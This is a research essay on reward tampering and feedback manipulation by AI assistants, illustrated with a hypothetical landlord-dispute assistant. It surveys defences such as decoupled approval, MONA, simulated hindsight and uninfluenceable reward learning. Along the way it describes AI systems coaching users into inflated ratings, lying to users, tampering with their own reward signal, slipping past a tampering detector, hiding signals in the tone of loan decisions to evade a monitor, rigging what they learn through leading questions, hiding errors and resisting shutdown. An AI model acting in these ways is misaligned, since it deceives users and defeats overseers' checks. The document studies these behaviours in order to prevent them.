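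The positive results in "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" depend on knowing that certain states are free of corruption, or that only a limited number are corrupt. For wellbeing, the developer would need some reports that the assistant could not have influenced, and would need to know which ones they were.

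## Can feedback be collected so that an action does not affect its own rating?

If an assistant talks to its user every day, there are few reports it could not have influenced. But a developer may not need uninfluenced reports. Coaching is rewarded in the landlord example because the action that distorts the rating also gets credit for that rating. If the developer prevents an action from getting credit for a rating it distorted, the ratings can stay distorted without teaching the assistant to distort them.

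One way is to collect the rating before the action. Uesato and colleagues describe a scheme in which the system sends a person a written description of a proposed action and waits for their rating before acting. Coaching can't raise a rating that the person gave before the coaching happened. However, somebody has to rate every step before the system can take it, which they consider impractical.

They call this kind of rating *approval*. It covers everything the person expects to follow from the action, so the system can pick the action with the highest expected approval at each step and ignore rewards from later steps. This is called *myopic optimisation*.

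### Taking one action and asking about another

*Decoupled approval* aims for the same protection without making anyone wait. At each step:

1. The system draws an action to take from its current policy.
2. It draws a second action, the *query*, independently from the same policy.
3. It takes the first action, and the person rates the query.
4. Training uses that rating only to make the query more or less likely in future.

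Suppose the assistant is equally likely to settle the dispute or coach the user. Without the influence of coaching, the user would give settling an approval rating of 1.0 and coaching a rating of 0. Coaching adds 1.5 to the user's next rating, whichever action it is for.

| Action the user rates | True approval | Average rating in ordinary training | Average rating in decoupled training |
|---|---|---|---|
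| Settle the dispute | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
| Coach the user | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

In ordinary training, the user always rates the action that the assistant has just taken, so only coaching gets the extra 1.5 points, and it is rated higher than settling. In decoupled training, whichever action the user is asked to rate, the assistant has just coached them half the time. Both ratings therefore rise by 0.75 on average, and settling is still rated 1.0 higher than coaching.

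The general proof is short. After each rating, the system changes its policy by this rule:

θ_new = θ + α × *d* × ∇log π(*k* | *s*)

Here θ is the policy's adjustable numbers, α is the step size, and *d* is the rating as the system receives it. π(*k* | *s*) is the probability of choosing action *k* in situation *s*, and ∇log π(*k* | *s*) is the direction in which to move θ to make *k* more likely. A higher rating moves θ further in that direction.

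Now suppose the rating is the true approval δ(*s*, *k*) plus a shift *c*, which depends on what the system has just done but not on the query. The average push is then:

E[*d* × ∇log π] = E[δ × ∇log π] + E[*c*] × E[∇log π]

The last term splits into a product only because the system drew *k* independently of the action that caused *c*. One factor, E[∇log π], is always zero. Making one action more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount, so the gradients cancel when weighted by how often the policy chooses each action. The last term is therefore zero, which leaves only the push from true approval.

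In the example, suppose one number controls the odds of settling. The average push towards settling is ½ × ½ × (1.75 − 0.75) = 0.25, the same as if coaching had no effect on ratings. In ordinary training it is ½ × ½ × (1.0 − 1.5) = −0.125, which is a push towards coaching.

A real scale has a maximum, so the shift won't be quite constant. If a user would rate two proposals 9 and 8 on a scale that stops at 10, adding 1.5 to each gives 10 and 9.5. That halves the gap between them but doesn't change their order.

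### When coaching promotes itself

The proof fails if the shift depends on the question. For example, an assistant might tell the user that people find its reminders about other people's scores especially helpful. This remark raises the user's opinion of such reminders but not their opinion of settling disputes.

Suppose this kind of coaching adds 3 points, but only to ratings of coaching. Settling still gets 1.0 in decoupled training. Half the questions about coaching follow an act of coaching, so coaching gets an average rating of 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5, and training now favours it.

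Uesato and colleagues call these *self-aggrandizing actions* and think that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. Some assumption is unavoidable, because no system can learn from ratings that might be wrong in any way at all. They suggest that the method may still work if such actions are rare enough, as it does in the example. If the assistant coaches with probability *p*, the average rating of coaching is 3 × *p*, which is below 1.0 when *p* is below one third. Training then makes coaching rarer, but it makes coaching more common if *p* is above one third.

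In ordinary training, coaching would get a rating of 3.0 no matter how rare it was. So decoupling helps even here, if the assistant starts out well behaved. A chatbot with safety training probably does, although Williams and colleagues found that ordinary training on ratings can make rare behaviour common within a few rounds.

### Ratings made of movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where the distance between two blocks on the floor encoded the rating that the system received. The system could change its own rating by pushing or throwing the blocks. Its task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then stand on a sensor that unlocked a door to a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and received ratings ever differed by more than 10.

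| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average points from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Comparison: rewards that blocks could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row is the benchmark. That system gained nothing from moving the blocks during training, so its 6% is presumably accidental. Decoupled approval matched that figure, even though the simulated rater did not try to penalize tampering.

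However, most of the improvement came before decoupling was added. Replacing rewards with approval of the action taken cut tampering from 78% to 18%, because a myopic system has no reason to look for the blocks and threw them only when it came across them on the way to the apples. In a second task, where the rater did penalise tampering, approval without decoupling led to tampering in just 1% of episodes, leaving nothing for decoupling to improve. The first task is probably the better guide to how an assistant would behave, because an assistant that talks to its user comes across the rating process in every conversation.

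The detector's failure should worry anyone who plans to filter out coaching. The detector was a neural network trained to recognise tampering, and it caught every episode with tampering when tested on a system that had not trained against it. The researchers then trained a new system, penalising it and ending the episode whenever the detector fired. That system learned to circle between the blocks and nudge each one slightly, and by the end of training it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

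The rater in these experiments was a network that could already do the task, and training took about 100 million steps. No group of users would answer that many questions. Other methods that learn from approval have mastered simple games with less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so far fewer questions may be enough, but nobody has shown this for a month of conversation.

### Ratings from different weeks

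Decoupling can also fail when a developer pools ratings from a period in which the assistant was changing. Suppose the assistant coaches 95% of the time in one week and 5% in the next, and draws its queries in the same proportions. Coaching adds 1.5 to every rating, as before. Most queries about coaching fall in the first week, when the assistant has usually just coached the user, and most queries about settling fall in the second. Averaged over both weeks, coaching scores 1.36 and settling scores 1.14.

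The two draws are independent within each week, but a change in the policy affects both of them. This can be corrected by giving each rating less weight the more common its query was at the time, so that both weeks count equally for both actions. The averages then return to 1.75 and 0.75. Uesato and colleagues found this problem in one of their two algorithms, which keeps a running average for each action. In a tiny test world, that algorithm learned to favour the right action in 98% of runs with the weighting and 15% without it.

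### Can a user rate their wellbeing in advance?

A life-satisfaction report describes a month that has already happened. The user can't say how satisfied they would have been if the assistant had done something else, so a developer can't decouple the standard question from the action the assistant took. The developer would have to replace it with a question about a proposed action, such as "Should the assistant offer your landlord these terms?"

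The user then has to predict the effects, and the guarantee assumes that the prediction is accurate. Uesato and colleagues accept that people will find it harder to judge actions the system doesn't take, because they never see the results. Diana, for example, might have rated her AI trainer's nudge lower if the trainer had asked her first.

Asking in advance works for the false settlement as long as the description is honest, because nobody would approve of "Tell me the dispute is settled when it isn't". But if the assistant writes the description itself, it has a reason to call the lie "reassuring news about the flat".

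The groundless fear of eviction causes the opposite difficulty. Asking the user whether the assistant should point out that the lease rules out eviction already tells them that it does. The simulated system could ask about pushing a block without pushing it, but a chat assistant acts by telling the user things, and describing what it might say tells them the same things. The developer could ask someone else, who would be harder to influence but might not know that the user was lying awake.

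Earlier actions can also affect the ratings. If last month's coaching taught the user to rate everything 1.5 points higher, the shift applies to every proposal and cancels out. But suppose a month of soothing conversation has persuaded the user that the deposit isn't worth the trouble, so that they now rate settling 0.2 and another soothing chat 0.6. These ratings differ from the old ones by more than a constant shift, so the change doesn't cancel out. Decoupled approval treats the new ratings as the user's true preferences and trains the assistant to chat. It gives the assistant no credit for having changed the user's mind, but it doesn't protect the user from the effects of a change that has already happened.

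Decoupled approval is a special case of a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that travel along chosen causal paths.

### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted rater

Most coaching would pay off later, when the survey arrives. Researchers at Google DeepMind have concentrated on delayed payoffs like this in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The name stands for *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. An ordinary system learns to choose the action with the highest reward now plus the highest expected rewards later. A MONA system learns to maximise only

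*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward for action *a* in situation *s*, and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves what comes next. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

The word "myopic" can mislead here. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) uses it to criticize training on what pleases users immediately while neglecting their long-term wellbeing. In MONA, only the training algorithm is myopic, and the person giving the rating is supposed to look months ahead.

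Farquhar and colleagues prove, using the same kind of causal diagram as the wellbeing graph, that a MONA system has an instrumental control incentive on its current situation and current rewards but not on any later ones. If an overseer rates each message when the assistant sends it, and the end-of-month report never enters the reward, then the assistant gets no reward for raising that report with a remark about what other people answer.

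The MONA paper tested this in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass, and its programs did badly on better tests. In another, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. Using nationality would have earned more reward, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary training led the model to describe the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, so the tone revealed nationality without the monitor detecting it. MONA prevented both tricks using the same ratings as ordinary training.

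The loan result is more relevant to wellbeing reports because an assistant could affect a survey answer through the tone of many conversations, without writing a sentence that a filter or a reader would object to.

MONA does not prevent tricks that work in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give flattery as an example, and the false claim that the dispute is settled is another. If the user is the overseer, they hear that the dispute is over and approve at once. To catch the false claim, the overseer would have to be someone who can see the correspondence with the landlord.

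The protection also depends on where the approval comes from. When the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish the loan decision and used the result to rate the rewritten application, the hidden signals came back. The researchers rank six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the landlord example.

| Source of the approval | What it would mean for the assistant |
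|---|---|
| The overseer asks whether the action would help them finish the job themselves | Safe, but rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is, given that the assistant will carry on | The usual recommendation; a misleading message can still fool the overseer |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Traders forecasting the report would expect coached users to answer higher |
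| The overseer acts out the rest, in a simulator or for real | The assistant could nudge the overseer into finishing a trick |
| The assistant acts out the rest in a simulator | Any trick that works in the simulator pays |
| What really happens | The same as ordinary training |

A developer could easily undo the benefit of a prediction market by having traders bet on the user's next life-satisfaction score. Good forecasters would see that coaching the user to report a higher score works, so the market would reward coaching. The bets have to be about how the user's life goes, and someone then has to judge that to settle them.

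The same problem affects one of the training signals that Anderson and colleagues suggest. In it, a model predicts a conversation's outcome from its early part, which supplies a reward before the outcome is known. If the outcome is a later report, the model will learn that coaching predicts good reports. Their easiest suggestion to carry out avoids this by scoring each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to see another person's side. This method doesn't require waiting for a report, but someone must first establish that these features benefit people.

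Later work suggests that replacing a perfect overseer with a learned one makes a system less likely to do its intended task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the third setting, a small grid on which a system should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In the original results, systems given ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs. Systems trained using MONA with a perfect overseer never did, and they behaved as intended in 99.9% of runs. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with simple models trained to recognise good and bad behaviour. With the best of these models, the system also never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

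A system that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, as Heath points out, so the absence of cheating isn't very reassuring. The training runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, and longer runs might have produced either more competence or more cheating.

Human overseers can at least attempt the task. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters imagined that a person who had asked for advice online followed each of four anonymous replies consistently for the next few months, then ranked the replies. This is close to the approval that MONA calls for. The assistant has had no earlier conversations with these raters, so it can't have shifted their standards, but the raters know much less about the person than the person does.

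### Waiting to see what happens

Alternatively, evaluators can rate simulated outcomes instead of predicting them. In *RLHS*, a second model, called a world model, simulates what happens after the user acts on the assistant's advice, and the evaluator gives a rating after seeing the result. The assistant can raise immediate ratings by inflating the evaluator's expectations. The simulated outcome does not have to depend on what the assistant said, as long as the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's instructions, so even a poor world model helps. In one comparison, simulated shoppers had an average benefit of −0.71 when the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, 0.18 when it was trained with outcomes from a large world model, and 0.12 when the small assistant model itself served as the world model.

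The researchers then had 200 people shop with two trained assistants. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to rely on the assistant to find out which products met it. The benefit in the table is −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest product that meets it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
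|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from whether buyers kept the product | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Anyone looking only at the first row would have thought the two assistants equally good.

Hindsight should deal with the false settlement in the same way. A simulator that follows the user's month forward will show that nobody comes to repair the flat. But, like asking users again weeks later, it does little about coaching, because a coached user would rate their life 1.5 points higher even if they saw it accurately.

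Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight more generally. Rating an action by its outcome, even a simulated one, rewards whatever produced that outcome, including tricks that nobody noticed, as the loan experiment showed. For future systems much more capable than people, they would rather rely on foresight and use other methods against one-step deception. The deception researchers have recorded in today's assistants, such as false claims about bookings and televisions, is mostly the one-step kind that hindsight catches.

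Real outcomes would be better evidence than simulated ones if a developer could get them. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) obtains such outcomes for the strategy game Freeciv, where the current score is often a poor guide to who ends up ahead. The researchers saved positions, replayed the game from each one to see how it turned out, and trained a judge on the results. The judge recognised promising positions more reliably than general-purpose language models.

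Nobody can rerun a user's month to compare the effects of different advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found initial evidence that people adjust how much they rely on an assistant's advice when they learn the right answers straight away. But the results of advice about money, diet or a career may take months to appear, and they depend on much besides the advice. If a landlord pays a user months after receiving a letter the assistant wrote, the user may not know whether the letter was the reason.

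## Can a system learn what a user values without influencing what it learns?

Decoupled approval doesn't stop an assistant from changing the goal it is supposed to learn, because training follows whatever the user approves of now, even if earlier conversations with the assistant changed their mind.

Developers usually fit a reward function first and then train a system to maximise it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that do both at once, so that what people tell the system changes what it later tries to achieve. In the paper's running example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever the parent answers. The child can earn 10 points if the answer is banker, but only 1 if it is doctor.

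Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who wants the most points asks the mother, and so picks a career by picking whom to ask. Now suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever career is right. Judged as a banker, the child would get 9 points by asking the mother and 10 by asking the father. Judged as a doctor, the child would get 0 and 1. Asking the father is better by both standards, but the child still asks the mother, because her answer leads to 9 points as a banker and the father's leads to only 1 as a doctor.

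An assistant could do the same to the user with the landlord. Suppose it must learn whether a user mostly needs repairs or calm evenings. It earns 1.0 point for settling the dispute for a user who needs repairs, 3.0 points for soothing a user who needs calm, and nothing for the wrong kind of help. Four in five users need repairs, and they say so when the assistant asks neutrally. But when it asks "Isn't peace of mind what really matters?", nine in ten users answer "calm", whatever they need.

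| Question | Learns "repairs" | Learns "calm" | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 1.4 |
| Leading | 10% | 90% | 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.8 |

An assistant that treats users' answers as accurate doubles its expected reward by asking the leading question. As a result, 72% of users are soothed when they need repairs.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

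Let *h* be the full record of what a system has done and observed, and let P(*R* | *h*) be the probability that its learning process gives to reward function *R* after that record. A learning process is *unriggable* if the expected result is the same whatever policy π the system follows:

Σₕ P(*h* | π) × E[*R* | *h*] is the same for every π

Here E[*R* | *h*] is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The condition must hold from every point in the record onwards. The leading question violates it because it changes the average from 80% repairs and 20% calm to 10% repairs and 90% calm.

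A process is *uninfluenceable* if it works by discovering facts about the world. Each possible world μ has to fix the probabilities of the reward functions, and the record may only help the system work out which world it is in:

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ_μ P(*R* | μ) × P(μ | *h*)

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. If a system updates its beliefs correctly, new evidence won't on average shift them toward any particular world, because its probability for each world, averaged over everything it might observe, equals its current probability for that world.

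An unriggable learning process can still be influenced. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss and is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the program makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

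They prove a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every record, and therefore the same best policy. The set of all deterministic worlds is always large enough.

The matching uninfluenceable process can involve strange reward functions. If the child thinks that all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the learning process is unriggable, since each parent is as likely to say "banker" as "doctor". But when the parents disagree, which parent the child asks still determines the career. Armstrong and colleagues give one of the uninfluenceable processes that match this one. In the world where both parents say "banker", it uses 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's. The theorem also applies to the chess program that loses on purpose,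 so matching an uninfluenceable process doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid with the two parents, some money (10 points for a banker) and a stethoscope (1 point for a doctor). Agents lost 0.1 points each turn. The standard agent learned from whichever parent it asked first. The other agent's goal was whatever the mother would say if asked. The scores below treat the mother's answer as correct.

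| What the parents would say | Kind of learning (standard agent) | Standard agent | Agent that follows the mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All combinations equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father, who is nearer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
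| Parents agree, on either career | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent can predict the answer and avoids asking. Until it asks, it values the money at half of 10 points, and asking would reduce that to zero. An assistant could similarly stop asking whether its soothing helps once it can guess that the user will say no.

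### Treating reports as evidence

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to make learning uninfluenceable. In *direct learning*, the system treats what the user values as a fixed unknown, θ, and treats the user's reports as evidence about it:

P(θ | report, action) ∝ P(report | θ, action) × P(θ)

The first term on the right is the *likelihood*, the probability of the report from a user with values θ after the system's action. If the likelihood is right, the assistant no longer gains by asking the leading question. Both kinds of user answer "calm" nine times in ten, so the answer carries no information, and the assistant still assigns only a 20% probability to the user valuing calm. Settling is then worth 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8 points and soothing 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.6, so the assistant settles the dispute.

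Now suppose the designer assumed that users answer truthfully nine times in ten, however the assistant phrases the question. The answer "calm" then raises the probability that the user needs calm to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 69%. Soothing is now worth about 2.1 points and settling 0.3. This assistant wouldn't ask a leading question to steer the user, because under its model no question can shift its beliefs on average. But if it happened to ask one, it would draw the wrong conclusion and soothe most of the people who need repairs.

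The system can't learn the likelihood from the reports, because it never observes θ. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the designer has to specify it. One common choice assumes that people usually pick the better option and make mistakes more often when the options are close in value. They object that this assumption doesn't describe data the system has tampered with, which includes coached reports.

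Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several reward functions can usually explain the same behaviour, so more observations of the same kind won't necessarily reveal what a user values. They also work out exactly how far people's behaviour can depart from the standard models before a system draws faulty conclusions about what they value.

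Recent work shows how much a model of the user has to include. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), what the assistant learns from an action depends on the person's whole strategy, including what they would have done in other circumstances. Similarly, a wellbeing rating of 8 from someone who would answer 8 in any month carries no information about this month. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that people already know how to get what they value. Its example is someone still finding out which films they like, whose early choices are a poor guide to their taste.

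A developer could try to teach people to make choices the way the learning algorithm assumes they do, instead of changing the algorithm's assumptions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes randomised experiments on this, including one that taught participants to calculate the quantity the algorithm assumes they use when comparing two options. But the researchers could first teach participants the true reward function, which nobody can do for wellbeing. Teaching users how to rate their lives numerically also comes close to coaching their answers. A developer could at least teach all users the same way, before they talk to the assistant.

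### When the system ignores a true complaint

A direct learner will ignore a complaint if its model treats the complaint as uninformative. That is right if the complaint is a slip, but a learner with a faulty model may also ignore correct complaints.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a system that can choose a safe action worth 1 point or a gamble worth 2 − 52θ points, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In one case in ten, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus. The faulty system values the gamble at 2 or 54 points, both more than 1, so nothing the human says can dissuade it. In 5% of cases, the system is faulty and θ is 1, so the gamble loses 50 points. These losses lower the average by 2.5 points, more than the human can gain in the other cases.

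Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty system has no reason to obey it. If the developers hard-code the system to obey, the human can get 0.9 points on average. But the system becomes dangerous again if it can avoid the states where the button works.

There is also a case for letting a system disregard what people tell it. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove that if people make mistakes, a robot that correctly infers what they value does better on average than one that follows every order. Their proof assumes that the robot's model is right, an assumption that Carey's faulty system violates.

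Milli and colleagues also found that a robot whose model leaves out something people care about disobeys too often, while one whose model includes irrelevant features errs towards obedience. If a developer's model allows for repairs and calm but not for a wish to be told the truth, the assistant may treat a complaint about the false settlement as noise. So it is safer to include too many possible values than too few. *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so a long list need not be an obstacle in itself. However, its assistant still learns its best response to a fixed model of human behaviour.

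Milli and colleagues also suggest a way to check the robot's model of a person's values. A robot that acts on the values that best explain the person's orders should nearly always follow the first order. If it would refuse that order, its model is probably missing something.

### What the user would have taught it

The other construction, the *counterfactual reward function*, doesn't use a likelihood. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. A system can't influence a reward function that someone wrote and put in an envelope an hour ago. If its goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. But if its goal is what someone *would have* written had nobody switched the system on, writing its own note doesn't help, because that note isn't evidence of what the person would have written.

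To apply this to any learning process, the designer picks a safe policy π_safe and defines the reward function in each possible world μ by what the process would have learned under that policy:

P(*R* | μ) = Σₕ P(*h* | π_safe, μ) × P(*R* | *h*)

For the user with the landlord, the safe policy might be to ask the neutral question once and do nothing else. The assistant would then pursue whatever the user would have asked for under that policy, so it could gain nothing by leading them towards "calm".

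According to Everitt and colleagues, a system can learn to predict these answers if the answers have stable causes that work the same way under the safe policy and the actual one. A developer could help by giving the plain version of the assistant to a random group of users and recording what they ask for. The system would still have to predict the answers of users outside that group.

The construction protects the goal from the assistant's influence, but not the measurement of whether the assistant has achieved it. If the user would have asked for a more satisfying life, the assistant still needs to find out how satisfied they are, and coaching can distort their report. To prevent this, the developer would also need something like the report the user would have given of the actual outcome without coaching.

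It can also discount good reasons for changing one's mind. Suppose that, after a month of accurate legal advice, the user decides on principle to take the landlord to a tribunal. Under the safe policy, the user would not have received the advice and would have wanted a quiet compromise, so the assistant keeps seeking one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such a system may ignore real changes in what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues made a similar objection to judging an assistant by the values a user would have developed without it.

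The designer could choose a safe policy that includes accurate legal advice, but would then have to decide which kinds of influence are good. In the grid experiments, the mother's answer counted as correct only because the safe policy was to go to her. If the safe policy had been to go to the father, "doctor" would have been correct whenever the parents disagreed in that way.

Direct learning also has difficulty with change, because it assumes that θ is fixed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets a person's preferences vary from round to round, but not in response to earlier rounds. This covers someone whose needs change when they have a child, but not someone who stops wanting their deposit back because the assistant persuaded them.

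Uninfluenceable learning also requires the designer to define correctly, in advance, what counts as asking the user and what counts as an answer. This has to happen in advance because, according to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

As a compromise, Everitt and colleagues suggest having the system plan as if nobody would change its learning process. It would then have no reason to resist a change. If the process started ignoring true complaints or good reasons, the developer could replace it with one that always returns the current reward function, and correct that function by hand.

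### Pressing or misleading the user to learn more

Neither construction removes the incentive to gather information. Without asking anything, the assistant does best by settling the dispute, which earns 0.8 points on average. If it knew for certain what each user needed, it would average 1.4. It would therefore accept annoying the user by up to 0.6 points to get a certain answer. Usually it would just ask, which is welcome, but Everitt and colleagues warn that a system might forcefully interrogate the user.

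A system might also mislead the user. Researchers often study this using *assistance games*, in which a person and an assistant share one reward function that only the person knows. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proves that, in one such model, the person does best by describing their preferences honestly, except possibly when they know in advance how those preferences will fluctuate. But the assistant's incentives can differ. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked whether an assistant with exactly the right goal would ever need to reduce what the person can see.

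One of their examples is encouraging. An assistant installs software whose error logging is switched off, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which gains 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, the experiment loses 0.5 points on average, so the person shouldn't run it. With a log, they can run it only when the installation worked, which gains 0.5 points on average. The best assistant therefore switches logging on, even though this reveals its own failures. In work on human feedback by Emmons's co-author Lang, by contrast, an agent learned to hide errors.

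Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant that knows only things the person also knows never needs to hide anything, as long as the person also plays the best strategy. They then describe three situations where hiding things can help the person.

The assistant may need to find out what the person wants. In one example, someone chooses between two computers that differ only slightly. The assistant makes one look like a different type of machine, so that the choice reveals which type the person prefers, and uses that knowledge later. The assistant in the landlord example could invent an offer of quick repairs without the deposit to see whether the user would accept it. It might learn more from this than from a neutral question, but it would have lied to the user. The assistant doesn't need such tricks if people can tell it what they want, as chat users usually can.

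An assistant may also hide information to communicate what it knows. Emmons and colleagues describe one that removes incompatible versions from a list of software because it has no other way to warn the person about them. The shorter list is more informative than the full one only if the person knows that the assistant does this. An assistant that can talk could explain which versions work, though explanations take time and people can misunderstand them.

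Finally, people sometimes choose better with less information. Suppose one of two settings is worth nothing and the other is worth 1 or 7 points, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact value, while a summary identifies only the better setting, so its reader expects that setting to be worth 4 points. In the model, people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. For one level of error, readers of the summary average 3.93 points and readers of the manual 3.86. The advantage is very small, and Emmons and colleagues haven't tested the prediction on real people.

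Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found that even an assistant that shares a perfectly rational person's goals sometimes avoids being switched off when it knows things the person doesn't. So catching an assistant hiding a landlord's letter doesn't by itself show a developer whether it was trying to help the user or to raise the wellbeing report.

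## Can the reward leave out effects that run through the reporting process?

Even with uninfluenceable learning, a developer needs a report that coaching hasn't distorted. One approach is to keep basing the reward on the report but leave out whatever the assistant added to it through the reporting process.

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, working from an idea of Chris Olah's, proposed a general rule for maximising a quantity while ignoring any effect that passes through one channel. Call the channel *B* and the outcome *C*. For the landlord assistant, *B* is the reporting process and *C* is the report. Let *d* be the system's current habits, written as a probability for each action, and let *d′* be habits it might adopt instead. The score of the alternative is:

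*v*_d(*d′*) = E[ *U*(*C*) ], with *A* ~ *d*, *A′* ~ *d′*, *B* ~ P(*B* | do(*A*)), *C* ~ P(*C* | do(*A′*), do(*B*))

Here *U* is the value of the outcome and "do" marks an intervention. The calculation has three steps:

1. Draw an action *A* from the current habits and let it determine the reporting process.
2. Draw an action *A′* from the alternative habits and let it determine everything else, with the reporting process held where step 1 left it.
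3. Score the report that results.

The system's habits satisfy the rule if no alternative scores higher than they do. If the assistant settles half the time and coaches half the time, the first draw adds 0.75 points to every score on average, so always settling scores 1.75 and always coaching scores 0.75. Decoupled approval gives the same scores, and it also separates the action that shifts the ratings from the action that gets the credit.

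Taylor's formula intervenes on *B* instead of just observing it, which blocks one way of exploiting the reward. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* considers a simpler formula, which fixes the probability of each value of *B* but uses the outcomes observed when *B* has that value. A later comment on the note describes how a system could exploit this with a lottery. Adapted to the landlord example, the assistant buys the user a lottery ticket and coaches them only if the ticket loses. Every uncoached user has then won the lottery, so the simpler formula credits the assistant with a jackpot when it evaluates the case without coaching. Taylor's formula switches the coaching off by intervention, which leaves the ticket's chance of winning unchanged.

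However, Taylor's rule can make a system ignore useful evidence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone will press a button. A machine sees the result and then makes either a paperclip, worth 3 points if the button is pressed, or a staple, worth 2 points if it isn't. Choosing based on the coin would score 2.5 points on average. But under the rule, the button's state comes from a separate imagined toss, so the toss the machine saw is irrelevant to its choice. It always makes paperclips and averages 1.5 points.

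### Delicate states and path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops the idea into a general method. It divides the state of the world into a robust part, *s*, and a *delicate* part, *z*. A delicate state is *subtle*, which means it is hard to specify a reward for, and *manipulable*, which means deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. The main example is a person's preferences. Few designers would want to specify which preferences users ought to have, and a recommender system can gain by making people's tastes more predictable.

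A state can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no ethical way to rank its possible values, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. The law may forbid deliberate influence on it, as with the market price of an asset. Designers may want to leave it alone because another system relies on it. Finally, a penalty for changing the state may be unenforceable because changing the state also disables the penalty. The reporting process is subtle for this last reason. A developer could ask users whether the assistant has pushed them towards generous answers, but users who have learned to answer generously might well say no.

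A *path-specific objective* scores an action as if the delicate state had developed the way it would have under a *default action*, such as doing nothing. In the notation of Farquhar and colleagues, the score of an action *a* is:

*U*_{π, Z_ā, a}(ε)

Here *ā* is the default action, *Z*_ā is the delicate state as it would have been after that action, and π is the policy the system expects to follow later. ε stands for all the background circumstances, such as how stubborn the landlord is. These are the same in the real and imagined courses of events, so evidence about them remains useful. Under this objective, the paperclip machine would follow the coin.

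If the reporting process is the delicate state, the change to the reward is small. In the formula for the report, *P(ā)* takes the place of *P(a)*:

counterfactual report(*a*) = *r*( *w*( *L(a)*, *B(a)* ), *P(ā)* )

Here *B* means the user's beliefs, as in the landlord example. The *counterfactual report* is the rating the user would give their life as it actually turned out if they answered as they would have after the default action.

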